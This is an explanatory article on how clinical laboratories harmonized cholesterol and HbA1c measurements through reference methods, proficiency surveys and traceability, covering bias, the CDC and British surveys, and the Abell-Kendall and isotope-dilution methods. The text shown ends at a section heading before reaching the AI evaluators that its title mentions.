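# How clinical laboratories brought cholesterol and HbA1c results into agreement, and whether AI evaluators could do the same

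## What the two tests measure and what disagreement between laboratories means

Clinical laboratories measure cholesterol to help estimate a person's risk of heart attack and stroke, and HbA1c, a form of haemoglobin with glucose attached, to diagnose and follow diabetes. Doctors compare both results with fixed numbers in national or international guidelines, so a result should mean the same thing whichever laboratory produced it, but for much of the twentieth century it did not. Chemists, manufacturers and governments introduced reference methods, surveys, certificates and legal rules to bring the results into agreement, while the instruments were also improving.

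Suppose a nurse draws one tube of blood, divides it and sends half to Laboratory A and half to Laboratory B. (All figures for these two laboratories are invented.) Laboratory A reports an HbA1c of 6.7% and Laboratory B reports 6.2%. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets the threshold for diabetes at 6.5% and defines 5.7% to 6.4% as prediabetes. Laboratory A's result therefore indicates diabetes and Laboratory B's indicates prediabetes, even though nobody mixed up the samples and both instruments are working properly.

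### Cholesterol

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that the body needs to build cell membranes and to make steroid hormones, vitamin D and bile acids. The liver makes most of it. It travels in the blood inside particles called lipoproteins, chiefly low-density lipoprotein (LDL), while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries it from the tissues back to the liver. Some lipoproteins, especially LDL, can lodge in artery walls and form plaque. The Association for Clinical Biochemistry's *Cholesterol (blood, plasma, serum)* (2012) explains that this is why total cholesterol in a blood sample is associated with cardiovascular risk.

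Doctors put the number into equations that estimate a patient's risk, and they also treat patients to reach numerical goals. The guideline described in the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) sets an LDL cholesterol goal below 100 mg/dL for people at borderline or intermediate risk, below 70 for those at high risk, and below 55 for patients with arterial disease who are at very high risk of further events. Laboratories usually calculate LDL cholesterol instead of measuring it. The classic formula subtracts HDL cholesterol and a fifth of the triglycerides (another blood fat) from total cholesterol, so an error in the total changes LDL by the same amount, which is a larger percentage of the smaller number. With a total of 150, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150, LDL comes to 70. If the laboratory measures the total 5% too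 high, LDL comes to 77.5, which is 11% too high and moves a high-risk patient from the threshold of 70 to above it.

The routine method measures cholesterol through three successive enzyme reactions in serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots, or in plasma. Much of the cholesterol is bound to fatty acids, and the enzyme cholesteryl ester hydrolase releases it. Cholesterol oxidase then makes the free cholesterol react with oxygen, which produces hydrogen peroxide. Finally, peroxidase uses the hydrogen peroxide to turn two colourless chemicals, phenol and 4-aminoantipyrine, into a coloured dye. The instrument measures how much light the dye absorbs, which increases with the amount of cholesterol.

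To convert absorbed light into a cholesterol concentration, the laboratory runs a calibrator, a material that the manufacturer supplies with a stated cholesterol value. Suppose the label reads 200 mg/dL but the calibrator contains 190. A patient whose true value is 190 will produce the same amount of dye as the calibrator, so the instrument will report 200. Every other patient's result will also be about 5% too high, and nothing inside the laboratory will look wrong. Even with a perfect calibrator, results can be wrong because the enzymes also react with some other sterols, including those from plants. The size of this error depends on what else is in the patient's blood.

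### HbA1c

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Its main adult form has two alpha and two beta chains, and HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached to the valine, an amino acid, at the end of the beta chain. No enzyme controls the attachment, so the amount that forms depends on how much glucose the haemoglobin meets and for how long. Red cells circulate for about 106 days according to English and Lenters-Westra's *HbA1c method performance*, or about 120 according to other sources. The share of haemoglobin in this form therefore reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, with the most recent weeks counting for more. A glucose test measures the level only at the moment the sample is taken. The HbA1c test also requires no fasting. Doctors use it to follow treatment, because large trials linked it to the risk of diabetic complications, and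 more recently to diagnose diabetes.

Laboratories report the result as a percentage or in millimoles per mole of haemoglobin, and 6.5% corresponds to 48 mmol/mol. (A reader who expects 65 has spotted something real: the percentage scale descends from a method that counted some other material as HbA1c.)

More than 100 HbA1c assays are on the market, based on five principles. Two of these separate the forms of haemoglobin by electrical charge, which attached glucose alters slightly. Weykamp's *HbA1c* reports that the pH values at which HbA1c and ordinary haemoglobin carry no net charge differ by only 0.02 units. In ion-exchange chromatography, the instrument passes haemoglobin through a column of charged material and washes it with increasingly salty solutions. The different forms leave the column at different times and appear as separate peaks. Capillary electrophoresis separates the forms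 by drawing them through a fine silica tube at thousands of volts.

In boronate affinity chromatography, boronic acid in the column holds any haemoglobin that carries glucose and lets the rest run through. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin at about fifteen places besides the one that defines HbA1c, so this method also captures other glycated forms. The manufacturer uses calibration to convert the result to an HbA1c value, which works because the other forms rise in proportion to HbA1c.

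Immunoassays use antibodies that recognise the attached glucose together with the first few amino acids of the beta chain. In enzymatic assays, one enzyme cuts off the glycated end of the chain, and another acts on the fragment to produce hydrogen peroxide, which forms a dye much as in the cholesterol test. Both assays need a separate measurement of total haemoglobin to express HbA1c as a share of it.

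The assays respond to different features of the molecule: its charge, its sugar, or one end of one chain. In most people these features vary together closely enough for the assays to agree. In someone with an inherited haemoglobin variant they may not, and an ion-exchange assay can then give a falsely high or low result when most immunoassays would be unaffected. Before anyone can say which result is right, someone has to define exactly what the test is meant to measure, which metrologists (specialists in measurement) call the measurand.

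### Bias, imprecision and total error

To see what went wrong with the divided blood sample, suppose its HbA1c is 6.4% by a reference measurement procedure and each laboratory measures it five times. A reference measurement procedure is a thoroughly characterised method for establishing target values.

| | Five results (%) | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 6.6, 6.8, 6.7, 6.8, 6.6 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 1.5% | +0.3 |
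| Laboratory B | 6.1, 6.3, 6.2, 6.3, 6.1 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.6% | −0.2 |

Bias is the systematic difference between a laboratory's average result and the target value. Imprecision is the scatter of repeated results around their own average, measured by the standard deviation. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, expressed as a percentage. Both laboratories meet Weykamp's goal for a single laboratory, which is a CV below 2% when HbA1c is reported in percent. Yet all five results from Laboratory A lie above the diagnostic line and all five from Laboratory B lie below it.

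Repeating the test protects well against scatter but not against bias. For a patient without clear symptoms, the American Diabetes Association requires two abnormal results, but both may come from the same test on two occasions. If results follow a normal distribution, a laboratory with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.1 would place this patient at or above 6.5% about 16 times in 100, and twice in a row only two or three times in 100. Laboratory A would do so 98 times in 100, and twice in a row about 95 times. A normal fasting glucose would not necessarily prevent the diagnosis, because under the association's rules two HbA1c results of 6.5% or more are enough even when glucose is below its own threshold. The association does ask doctors to look for an analytical problem when the two tests disagree consistently and by a lot, but a bias of 0.3 may well be too small to make them suspect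 one.

If the patient later switches from Laboratory A to Laboratory B, their HbA1c will appear to fall by half a percentage point. Weykamp notes that clinicians generally read a change of that size as real, so the doctor may conclude that a diet worked when it had no effect. The effect across a population is larger, though less visible. Theodorsson (2023) points out in *Standardization and Harmonization* that a positive bias moves the whole distribution of results upwards, which increases the number of healthy people who receive a diagnosis.

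Bias between laboratories matters even though a person's cholesterol varies more over time than the method does. The Association for Clinical Biochemistry gives a coefficient of variation of 8.2% within one person, against about 4.5% for the method. Averaging results from four visits halves the variation within a person, but a 5% laboratory bias stays at 5% however many visits are averaged.

Total error combines both faults into one figure that can be held to a single limit. A common version adds the size of the bias to 1.65 standard deviations, so about one result in twenty has an error larger than that figure. Laboratory A's total error is 0.3 + 0.165, or roughly 0.47 percentage points, and Laboratory B's is roughly 0.37. A task force of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) allows 5 mmol/mol at a level of 50, which is about 0.46 on the percentage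 scale, so Laboratory A just fails and Laboratory B passes. But total error doesn't distinguish bias from imprecision. A laboratory with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.28 would have the same total error as Laboratory A, though its errors would average out over repeated tests while Laboratory A's bias would remain.

When many laboratories measure the same sample, the spread of their results gives a between-laboratory CV, which reflects both their different biases and their random scatter. English and Lenters-Westra put this CV above 20% for HbA1c before 1993. For a sample with an average result of 6.5%, that would mean a standard deviation of at least 1.3 percentage points, with roughly a third of laboratories reporting less than 5.2% or more than 7.8%.

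### From a pure substance to a patient's result

The remedy for bias is to tie every laboratory's calibration to the same reference. The standard definition of traceability, which Westgard's *Quality Requirements and Standards* quotes, requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" between a result and a stated reference, with each link adding some uncertainty. For cholesterol, the chain is roughly as follows.

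1. A national measurement institute prepares very pure cholesterol and certifies its purity. Chemists can weigh it, so they know how much cholesterol a solution of it contains.
2. A reference laboratory uses such solutions to calibrate the reference measurement procedure. This is slow work: the chemist extracts the cholesterol from the serum before measuring it, to get rid of much that could interfere.
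3. With that procedure the reference laboratory assigns values to samples of human serum.
4. The manufacturer measures those samples by its own routine method and sets the stated value of its calibrator so that the method reproduces the assigned values.
5. The hospital laboratory calibrates its instrument with the manufacturer's calibrator and measures the patient's sample.

For HbA1c, mixtures of purified HbA1c and unglycated haemoglobin are at the top, and pooled blood from donors takes the place of the serum. The pooled blood is needed because the purified mixtures do not behave like patients' blood in routine HbA1c methods, so a manufacturer who calibrated directly with the mixtures would introduce a new error.

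An error at any link in the calibration chain passes to everything below it. If the manufacturer gives its calibrator the wrong value, every laboratory that buys it inherits the same bias, so the manufacturer should correct it. English and Lenters-Westra warn laboratories against working out their own correction factors from survey results, since this breaks the chain. Badrick, Beasley-Green and colleagues (2026), in *Result harmonization in medical laboratories*, conclude that recalibration cannot fix a method that responds to the wrong substance, and that its manufacturer should re-engineer it.

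### Standardization and harmonization

Standardization means reaching agreement by tracing results to a reference measurement procedure and a defined measurand. Many tests have no such procedure. The alternative is harmonization, in which manufacturers align their methods with a chosen comparison method or a consensus value, often by applying a slope and an intercept to their results. The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM), an international body that lists approved reference methods and materials, defines harmonization in *Harmonization as a method for standardization in Laboratory medicine* (2023) as a route for use when suitable higher references "are not available". But many writers, including Theodorsson, use the word for both routes.

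Harmonized results can agree with one another and still be wrong. If Laboratory A aligned itself with Laboratory B, both would report 6.2% for a sample whose reference value is 6.4%. Whether this harms the patient depends on which method researchers used to set the 6.5% diagnostic threshold. If they used Laboratory B's method, 6.2% would be the right number to compare with the threshold. If they used an unbiased method, both laboratories would now miss the same patients. More generally, Badrick and colleagues point out that a threshold from a clinical study works in practice only if later results are free of bias or the bias is known and managed.

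Theodorsson prefers standardization where possible, because laboratories around the world can reproduce a pure substance over decades. A comparison method is a particular set of reagents and equipment, and if it drifts, everything aligned with it drifts too.

### How surveys grade a laboratory

A laboratory cannot detect its own bias, so someone outside has to check for it. In external quality assessment (EQA), called proficiency testing (PT) when the results are graded, an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories. The laboratories measure the samples as they would a patient's, without knowing the concentrations, and return the results for comparison with a target. *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment* (Miller, Jones, Horowitz and Weykamp, 2011) shows how much the value of this comparison depends on where the target comes from.

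In peer-group grading, the target is the mean or median result of the laboratories that use the same method, usually the same manufacturer's instrument and reagents. Suppose Laboratory A's bias comes from the manufacturer's calibrator. Its peers then also report 6.7%, so the target is 6.7% and Laboratory A gets full marks. Peer-group grading can still identify a laboratory that runs the method badly, but it cannot detect a bias in the method itself. Accuracy-based grading takes its target from a reference measurement procedure, so the target is 6.4% and the grade reflects Laboratory A's error of 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy-based grading matters most for tests whose results doctors compare with a fixed decision value, such as cholesterol and HbA1c.

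Organisers cannot simply switch to accuracy-based grading, because it requires commutable samples. A reference or survey material is commutable if methods respond to a given amount of the substance in it as they do to the same amount in patient samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that commutability is specific to pairs of methods, so a material may be commutable for only some pairs.

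Organisers usually process their samples so that the samples last and survive shipping. Processing can produce a matrix effect, a change in the result caused by the rest of the sample rather than the substance being measured. If Laboratory A then misses the reference target by 0.3, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the sample, as *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) explains.

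## Surveys that exposed the disagreement, 1947 to the 1980s

The organisers of the first large surveys sent out simple solutions they had made themselves, so they did not have to worry about how processing affects serum. They knew what each solution contained, so a wrong result was very likely the laboratory's error.

The survey that W. P. Belk and William Sunderman published in 1947 grew out of a private exchange of serum. According to WSLH Proficiency Testing, an American survey organiser, Sunderman, of the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues elsewhere in the state kept finding inaccurate results, and in 1945 they agreed to analyse one another's samples. They did so badly that a committee of the state medical society asked for a check of the common chemical tests in hospitals throughout Pennsylvania. According to *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses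 and future*, Belk and Sunderman sent around 60 laboratories water-based solutions of nine substances, with none of the proteins and fats that complicate the analysis of blood. Even so, they judged on average only 35% of the results satisfactory, about 50% unsatisfactory and the other 15% gross errors.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP), the professional body of the doctors who direct many American laboratories, repeated the exercise nationally in 1949. Its *First CAP Chemistry Survey* reports that the exercise was planned for 100 to 200 laboratories but grew to 650, about 500 of which returned results. The laboratories received glucose, urea, chloride and calcium in water, and cholesterol in chloroform, each at two concentrations. The results varied so much that the college's governors delayed publication because they first wanted methods for improving performance.

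In Britain, Wootton and King of the Postgraduate Medical School in London sent laboratories a serum for calcium analysis in 1952 and published their comparison of hospitals the next year. Whitehead (1980) reports in *Assessing the Analytical Quality of the Clinical Laboratory* that half the laboratories called the calcium normal, a quarter high and a quarter low. At most half of them could be right, so the problem was clear even without a set limit for acceptable error.

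Wootton (1962), in *Normal variations in blood constituents*, later worked out what kind of error caused such results. In one test he reports, 36 laboratories analysed a solution known to contain 112 mg of urea per 100 ml. Their average was close, at 105, but the between-laboratory CV was 26%, so a hospital that picked one of them at random might receive any figure from 50 to 160. Wootton argued that results within a single laboratory could not vary that widely, because doctors would then be unable to see the small changes that they did see in their patients. Studies that measured the variation within and between laboratories separately confirmed this. Most laboratories were fairly consistent in their own results but disagreed with each other, like Laboratories A and B with their divided tube of blood. Wootton advised great caution in comparing absolute values between laboratories, but expected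 a repeat of the surveys to go much better now that laboratories could check their results against standard serums.

### How much error to allow

Tonks (1963), in *A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations*, surveyed 170 Canadian laboratories and found that many lacked both accuracy and precision. The paper is remembered mainly for its rule for judging a result, which ties the permitted error to the spread of values among healthy people:

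Allowable error (%) = ± (¼ of the normal range ÷ mean of the normal range) × 100, with a maximum of ±10%

For sodium, with a normal range of 135 to 145, a quarter of the range is 2.5 and the mean is 140, so the limit is ±1.8%. Cholesterol varies far more from person to person. If its normal range is 150 to 250 mg/dL (round numbers chosen for illustration), the formula gives ±12.5%, and the maximum lowers the limit to ±10%. A laboratory could report anything from 180 to 220 for a true value of 200 and still pass.

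The fraction is a quarter because, if the normal range covers two standard deviations on either side of the average, a quarter of it equals one standard deviation of the natural variation between people. To keep nearly all its results within that distance of the true value, a laboratory needs an analytical standard deviation about half as large. *Requirements for Analytical Performance in Clinical Chemistry* (Elion-Gerritzen, 1978) therefore describes the rule as a ratio of about 2 to 1 between biological and analytical variation, and lists it alongside stricter proposals of 3 to 1, 4 to 1 and 5 to 1. Cotlove and colleagues objected to judging analytical error against the variation between people. They wanted to compare it with the variation within one person, which is what matters when a doctor follows a patient over time.

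Finkel and Miller (1973) pointed out in *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States* that the rule is also circular. Chemists find the normal range by measuring healthy people, so the range already includes analytical error, and the worse laboratories are at a test, the more error the rule allows. If the analytical standard deviation is as large as the biological one, the measured range will be too wide by a factor of the square root of two, or about 41%, and the rule will allow 41% more error than it should, up to the maximum.

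The US Center for Disease Control (CDC) graded even more leniently in the early 1970s. It calculated three ranges for each sample: the central 95% of the volunteer laboratories' results, the full span of the reference laboratories' results, and a clinical range like Tonks's. It accepted any result between the lowest of the three lower limits and the highest of the three upper limits. Finkel and Miller observe that at most 5% of the volunteers could fail the first criterion, however poor the whole group was.

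### Two years of testing in the United States

By then the federal government had made testing compulsory for laboratories that handled samples across state lines. To find out whether the testing worked, the health department asked the National Bureau of Standards, the country's measurement institute, for two studies.

Finkel and Rowen (1973), in *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics*, examined results that 268 licensed laboratories and several hundred others, most of them volunteers, had sent to CDC between July 1969 and the autumn of 1971. CDC generally mailed three samples every three months. Finkel and Rowen calculated each result's percentage difference from a target, which was the average of at least 30 reference laboratories. For example, a laboratory that reported 185 mg/dL of cholesterol against a target of 166.5 was 11% too high. They then arranged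 the results by how long each laboratory had been taking part and found no meaningful change in average accuracy in either group for any of the substances tested.

The laboratories' results did come closer together on most tests, though their collective average moved no nearer to the target. Finkel and Rowen averaged errors with their signs attached, so a laboratory that was 11% too high cancelled out another that was 11% too low. Such an average can stay near zero whether laboratories are converging or drifting apart. The standard deviation is a better measure of agreement, and it fell for most tests in both groups, often more among the volunteers.

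Finkel and Rowen thought the programme had probably made the laboratories more consistent, but they had no untested laboratories for comparison. The number of participants also at least tripled during the two years, and laboratory technology was changing. The volunteers often improved more than the licensed laboratories, which could lose their licences, so there is little reason to credit the penalties for the improvement.

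Finkel and Miller compared licensed laboratories with others. They mailed samples to 1,195 laboratories, from doctors' offices to large commercial firms, and about 1,000 took part. In chemistry, the licensed laboratories did no better than other large laboratories, many of which had no routine proficiency testing. In bacteriology, they did much better, misidentifying 7.6% of the cultures, while all the other laboratories misidentified 19.4%. Finkel and Miller inferred that CDC's testing had improved bacteriology considerably but chemistry relatively little. This inference is shaky because the licensed laboratories may have been better at bacteriology all along, but a small experiment in New York City produced a similar pattern. The city's health department gave workshops to laboratories that had performed poorly and compared them with similar laboratories that received no help. According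 to Finkel and Rowen's summary, the bacteriology workshops led to better results than repeated testing alone, while the chemistry workshops made no difference.

A likely reason is that laboratories learn more from a failed test in bacteriology than in chemistry. A laboratory that mistakes one bacterium for another learns exactly what it got wrong, but one whose cholesterol results are 11% too high can't tell whether the fault lies in the calibrator, the reagents, the instrument, the method or the technician. More careful work will not remove a fault in a purchased calibrator or in the method itself. CDC could suggest remedies and ultimately revoke a licence, but the threat of revocation gave a laboratory a reason to improve without identifying the cause of its error.

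Westgard QC, a laboratory training company, quotes a later CAP study in which directors investigated repeated failures. Half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem. The survey's format or materials caused only 4.4% of the failures.

The British national scheme, which began in July 1969 with 200 laboratories, gave its participants more to act on. Whitehead, who ran it, sent out serum every two weeks and returned the results within ten days of its arrival. Each laboratory could see how its own result compared with those of others using the same method, and how the different methods compared with one another. Whitehead also devised a score:

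Variance index = (percentage difference from the method's mean ÷ a fixed CV for that test) × 100

For each test, the fixed CV was the lowest that the scheme had recorded in its first two years. For cholesterol it was 7.6%, so a laboratory that differed from its method's mean by 7.6% scored 100. Because the divisor never changed, a falling score meant that results really were getting closer together. The average across all tests fell steadily between late 1972 and mid-1975, and Whitehead's 1980 paper gives it as 68. Normally distributed results with a CV equal to the fixed one would have an average score of about 80, so the typical spread by then was about 15% narrower than the lowest recorded in the first two years.

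Whitehead attributes the improvement to better internal quality control and to laboratories adopting methods that did well in the surveys. That is plausible, though again there were no untested laboratories for comparison. Like any peer-group grade, the index also misses errors shared by all users of a method.

### The spread of cholesterol results

Finkel and Rowen named cholesterol as one of the two tests that gave laboratories the most difficulty. The following between-laboratory CVs are calculated from the averages and standard deviations in Finkel and Miller's 1971 and 1972 survey, for two samples averaging about 148 and 94 mg/dL.

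| Laboratories | CV at about 148 mg/dL | CV at about 94 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed for interstate work | 8.4% | 15.1% |
| Independent, approved for Medicare | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| In accredited hospitals | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| In doctors' offices | 10.7% | 17.7% |
| In smaller hospitals, approved for Medicare | 12.5% | 15.1% |

These figures make the laboratories look slightly better than they were, because Finkel and Miller discarded extreme results before calculating them. Cholesterol lost 2.9% of its results, a larger share than any other test. The columns also show that comparing CVs from surveys that used different concentrations can be misleading, since the same laboratories had much higher CVs on the weaker sample.

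With that caution, agreement between laboratories clearly improved. Finkel and Miller compared the scatter across the chemistry tests in their survey with that in 11 others, and found more scatter in CAP's 1949 survey, Tonks's 1963 survey, a 1968 Italian survey and CDC's first survey, also in 1968. CAP's own comparison, cited by Finkel and Rowen, also showed significant improvement over about 20 years, although New York City's figures showed none between 1964 and 1968. For cholesterol, American laboratories had reached a CV of roughly 8% to 13% at ordinary concentrations by 1972, and British laboratories had reached 7.6% on their best occasion. No programme certified manufacturers' cholesterol methods until after 1985, so certification cannot have contributed to the improvement before then.

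Better methods and machines probably helped laboratories improve. In Finkel and Miller's survey, automated methods were usually at least as accurate as manual versions of the same chemistry and considerably more precise, while ready-made kits gave the most scattered results. In Britain, too, the laboratories that relied most on automation had the best scores. Finkel and Rowen found that the analytical method was associated with a detectable difference in accuracy, but a supervisor's degree and membership of other testing programmes were not. They could not be sure that the method was the cause, because each laboratory used only one method for each test and the better laboratories may have chosen the better methods. The effects of surveys and machines also cannot be neatly separated, because laboratories could use the surveys to decide which machine to buy.

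### Agreement without a true value

Finkel and Miller could not be sure that their participants' cholesterol results centred on the right value, because nobody knew how much cholesterol the samples contained. For most substances, their supplier stripped the serum and added back a weighed amount, but it could not do this for cholesterol. The supplier measured 160 mg/dL in the higher sample, while 15 leading laboratories averaged 133. The participants averaged about 148, 11% above the leading laboratories and 8% below the supplier. For the lower sample, the participants averaged about 94 and the leading laboratories 74, a gap of 27%.

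Finkel and Miller chose the leading laboratories' average as the target. By that standard, the most precise method was biased. It was an automated colour reaction run directly on serum, without first extracting the cholesterol. Nearly half of the licensed laboratories used it, and their results had a CV of only 6% but averaged 149, which was 12% above the target. The two methods closest to the target both began with extraction, and only 5.9% of all participants used them. A laboratory that switched to the automated method would therefore have helped to reduce the national CV while moving away from the target. The size of the bias is uncertain, because stripping the serum may itself have interfered with some methods.

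The same problem affected judgements of whether results were good enough for medicine. Finkel and Miller allowed a between-laboratory standard deviation of 15 mg/dL for cholesterol, based on how much cholesterol varies in healthy people. Participants met the precision standard for only one of seven chemistry tests, cholesterol. But when Finkel and Miller compared the results with the target instead of the group's own average, no type of laboratory had more than half of its cholesterol results within acceptable limits.

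The surveys also could not show how laboratories treated ordinary patients' samples. Participants knew which samples were tests, and Finkel and Rowen note that they could give them to their most experienced staff and take extra care. Some licensed laboratories split the sample and sent half to another laboratory to confirm the answer. Voluntary surveys also missed some of the worst performers. One consulting pathologist told a hospital not to join Finkel and Miller's survey because the hospital's laboratory was not very good. The published CVs therefore reflect laboratories' best work more than their routine work on patients' samples.

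Some organisers tried to avoid this problem by using results that laboratories had already reported for patients. Finkel and Rowen summarise an Australian survey of 1969 that collected sets of 90 patient results for each test alongside the usual serum samples. Its organisers concluded that the patient results were at least as informative as the serum samples, and that a few survey samples could describe laboratories as a group but were nearly useless for judging any one of them. But patient averages also depend on whom a laboratory serves. A laboratory that serves a heart clinic should report higher cholesterol than one that serves a maternity ward, even if both measure it perfectly.

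## How CDC built a reference method for cholesterol, 1950s to 1980s

Finkel and Miller had no agreed true value for cholesterol in 1972. CDC had been working on the problem since the 1950s, but mainly for laboratories that served heart disease research rather than those that tested ordinary patients.

The Framingham Study began in 1948 to follow residents of a Massachusetts town and see who developed heart disease. Its first report that total cholesterol was associated with the risk came in 1957, according to *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing* (Miida, 2024). A study can find such an association even if its laboratory has a constant bias, because the bias doesn't change the order of people's results. But the cholesterol value recorded for each level of risk will be wrong. Suppose a study's laboratory reads 10% too high, so that men with a true value of 220 mg/dL are recorded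 at 242. A doctor elsewhere whose laboratory correctly reports 242 for a patient will underestimate the patient's risk by relying on the study's figure for 242.

Long studies can also outlast their measurement methods. If the laboratory changes to a method that reads 5% lower, everyone's cholesterol will seem to have fallen by 5%. This risk mattered a great deal in the Lipid Research Clinics trial, which gave a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo to 3,806 men with high cholesterol and followed them for 7.4 years. According to GAO's *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, 7% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, against 8.6% of those on the placebo. Randomization made the two groups comparable, but to estimate how much benefit came with a given fall in cholesterol, the investigators needed measurements that stayed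 consistent over the years and between clinics.

*An approach to accurate and precise lipid measurements* (Myers, Cooper and Winn, 1989) traces CDC's standardization programmes to epidemiologists' need for comparable values. By 1989 CDC had supported such programmes for more than 30 years, together with the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the federal agency for heart research, and over 500 laboratories had taken part. The first programme had to start by preparing very pure cholesterol as a standard, finding out whether freeze-dried human serum would make a suitable test material, and measuring how far laboratories disagreed. From 1961 CDC also housed a reference centre for blood lipids for the World Health Organization. The centre's medical director, Gerald Cooper, also chaired the study group on a reference method for cholesterol, according to *Gerald R. Cooper, PhD*,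 a profile by ADLM, the American association for laboratory medicine.

### The Abell-Kendall method

CDC based its reference method on the Abell-Kendall method, which Abell, Levy, Brodie and Kendall published in 1952. It is slow, and most of the work comes before the measurement.

The chemist first treats a measured volume of serum with potassium hydroxide dissolved in alcohol. This splits the cholesterol esters, in which cholesterol is bound to a fatty acid, so that all the cholesterol is free. The step is necessary because the final colour reaction is stronger with esters than with the same amount of free cholesterol. A routine method that skipped this step and used free cholesterol as its standard would read too high, by an amount that depended on how much of the patient's cholesterol was in esters. That may help explain why the automated method in Finkel and Miller's survey, which ran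 the colour reaction directly on serum, averaged 12% above their target.

Next the chemist shakes the mixture with hexane, an oily solvent. The original method used petroleum ether, and the *Review of methods for the determination of cellular cholesterol content* says the change made the work much safer. Cholesterol dissolves in the hexane, while proteins, salts, sugars and the soaps the alkali has made from fats stay in the watery layer. Bilirubin, the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice, also stays there. In a direct method, bilirubin can turn green in the reagent, and the instrument then counts it as cholesterol.

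The chemist evaporates a measured portion of the hexane and adds the Liebermann-Burchard reagent, a mixture of acetic anhydride, acetic acid and concentrated sulfuric acid. The reagent turns cholesterol green, and an instrument measures how much light the solution absorbs at a wavelength of 620 nanometres. Water destroys acetic anhydride, so using a dry residue removes another source of error found in direct methods. The colour deepens and then fades, so the chemist has to time each reading.

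Finally, the chemist compares the reading with those from solutions made with a weighed amount of purified cholesterol. The only uncertainty in these solutions is how pure the cholesterol was, whereas a hospital laboratory has to trust the value a manufacturer assigned to its calibrator.

Dutch researchers tested whether such a method could bring ordinary laboratories into closer agreement. *Minimizing interlaboratory variation in routine assays of serum cholesterol* reports that they mailed three pools of human serum with Abell-Kendall values, along with five other sera to measure, to 31 laboratories and later to 138. When they used the three pools to calibrate the laboratories' results, the standard deviation between laboratories fell by at least half. This is better evidence than the surveys of the 1960s and 1970s, because the laboratories kept their own methods, so newer machines cannot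 explain the change. Patients' results might not have improved as much, since the calibrators and the test samples were both pooled serum and may have shared peculiarities that patients' samples lack.

### Isotope dilution

An Abell-Kendall result is accurate only if the chemist recovers all the cholesterol and nothing else in the sample adds to the green color being measured. To check this, chemists needed a second method with different weaknesses. The National Bureau of Standards developed one for a study group of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry. White, Welch and colleagues (1980) described it in *Total serum cholesterol by isotope dilution/mass spectrometry*.

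The method begins with cholesterol made with deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, in place of seven hydrogen atoms. A molecule of this labelled cholesterol weighs seven units more than an ordinary one but behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. The chemist mixes a weighed amount of it into a weighed amount of serum, splits the cholesterol esters, separates the cholesterol and converts it into a compound that evaporates easily. A gas chromatograph isolates this compound, and a mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by mass, compares the signal from ordinary cholesterol at mass 458 with that from labelled cholesterol at 465.

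Suppose the chemist adds 2.000 mg of labelled cholesterol to 1.000 g of serum. To interpret the signals, the chemist also prepares two mixtures of ordinary and labelled cholesterol in known proportions, one below the expected result and one above it, and measures them just before and just after the serum. The readings below are invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary ÷ labelled, by weight | Ordinary ÷ labelled, by signal |
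|---|---|---|
| Lower mixture | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Serum | unknown | 0.95 |
| Higher mixture | 1.05 | 1.03 |

The serum's signal ratio lies one fifth of the way from 0.93 to 1.03, so its weight ratio lies one fifth of the way from 0.95 to 1.05, which is 0.97. The serum therefore contained 0.97 × 2.000 = 1.94 mg of cholesterol per gram. A decilitre of serum weighs about 102.5 g, so the concentration is 1.94 × 102.5, or about 199 mg/dL.

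If the chemist then loses a fifth of the cholesterol during the separation, about 1.55 mg of ordinary and 1.60 mg of labelled cholesterol remain, and the ratio is still 0.97. The same loss from an Abell-Kendall sample would lower the result by a fifth. However, isotope dilution does not correct for esters that the chemist fails to split. These would still make the result too low, because the labelled cholesterol is added in free form while most of the serum's own is in esters.

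White and colleagues applied the method four times over several weeks to each of five serum pools and estimated a CV of 0.36% for a single measurement. They also checked for interfering substances by repeating measurements at several other masses, where interference would have changed the result, and found none. The Bureau called this a definitive method. According to *The Development of Definitive Methods for Organic Serum Constituents* (Welch, Cohen and colleagues, 1988), such a method must rest on sound theory, tie its accuracy to an absolute physical quantity, be thoroughly tested for error and give results very close to the true value.

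A definitive method gives accurate results only if its standard is pure. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm had separately developed an isotope dilution method for cholesterol, and its results on the same serum pools differed from the Bureau's by a few percent. *Comparison of two isotope dilution/mass spectrometric methods* (1982) traces the difference to the Swedish standard, which contained some lathosterol, a compound closely related to cholesterol. When the Karolinska chemists repeated the analyses with the Bureau's cholesterol, the average difference fell to 0.2%.

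The Bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a revised version of the method in 1989 and was still using it when it compared results with nine other national institutes in 2012. Seven of the nine agreed with NIST (Wise, Phinney and Duewer, 2018, *CCQM-K6.2 Determination of Total Cholesterol in Human Serum*). All nine used isotope dilution, but one institute's result was 27% too low, so using isotope dilution does not guarantee an accurate result.

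### A small, steady difference

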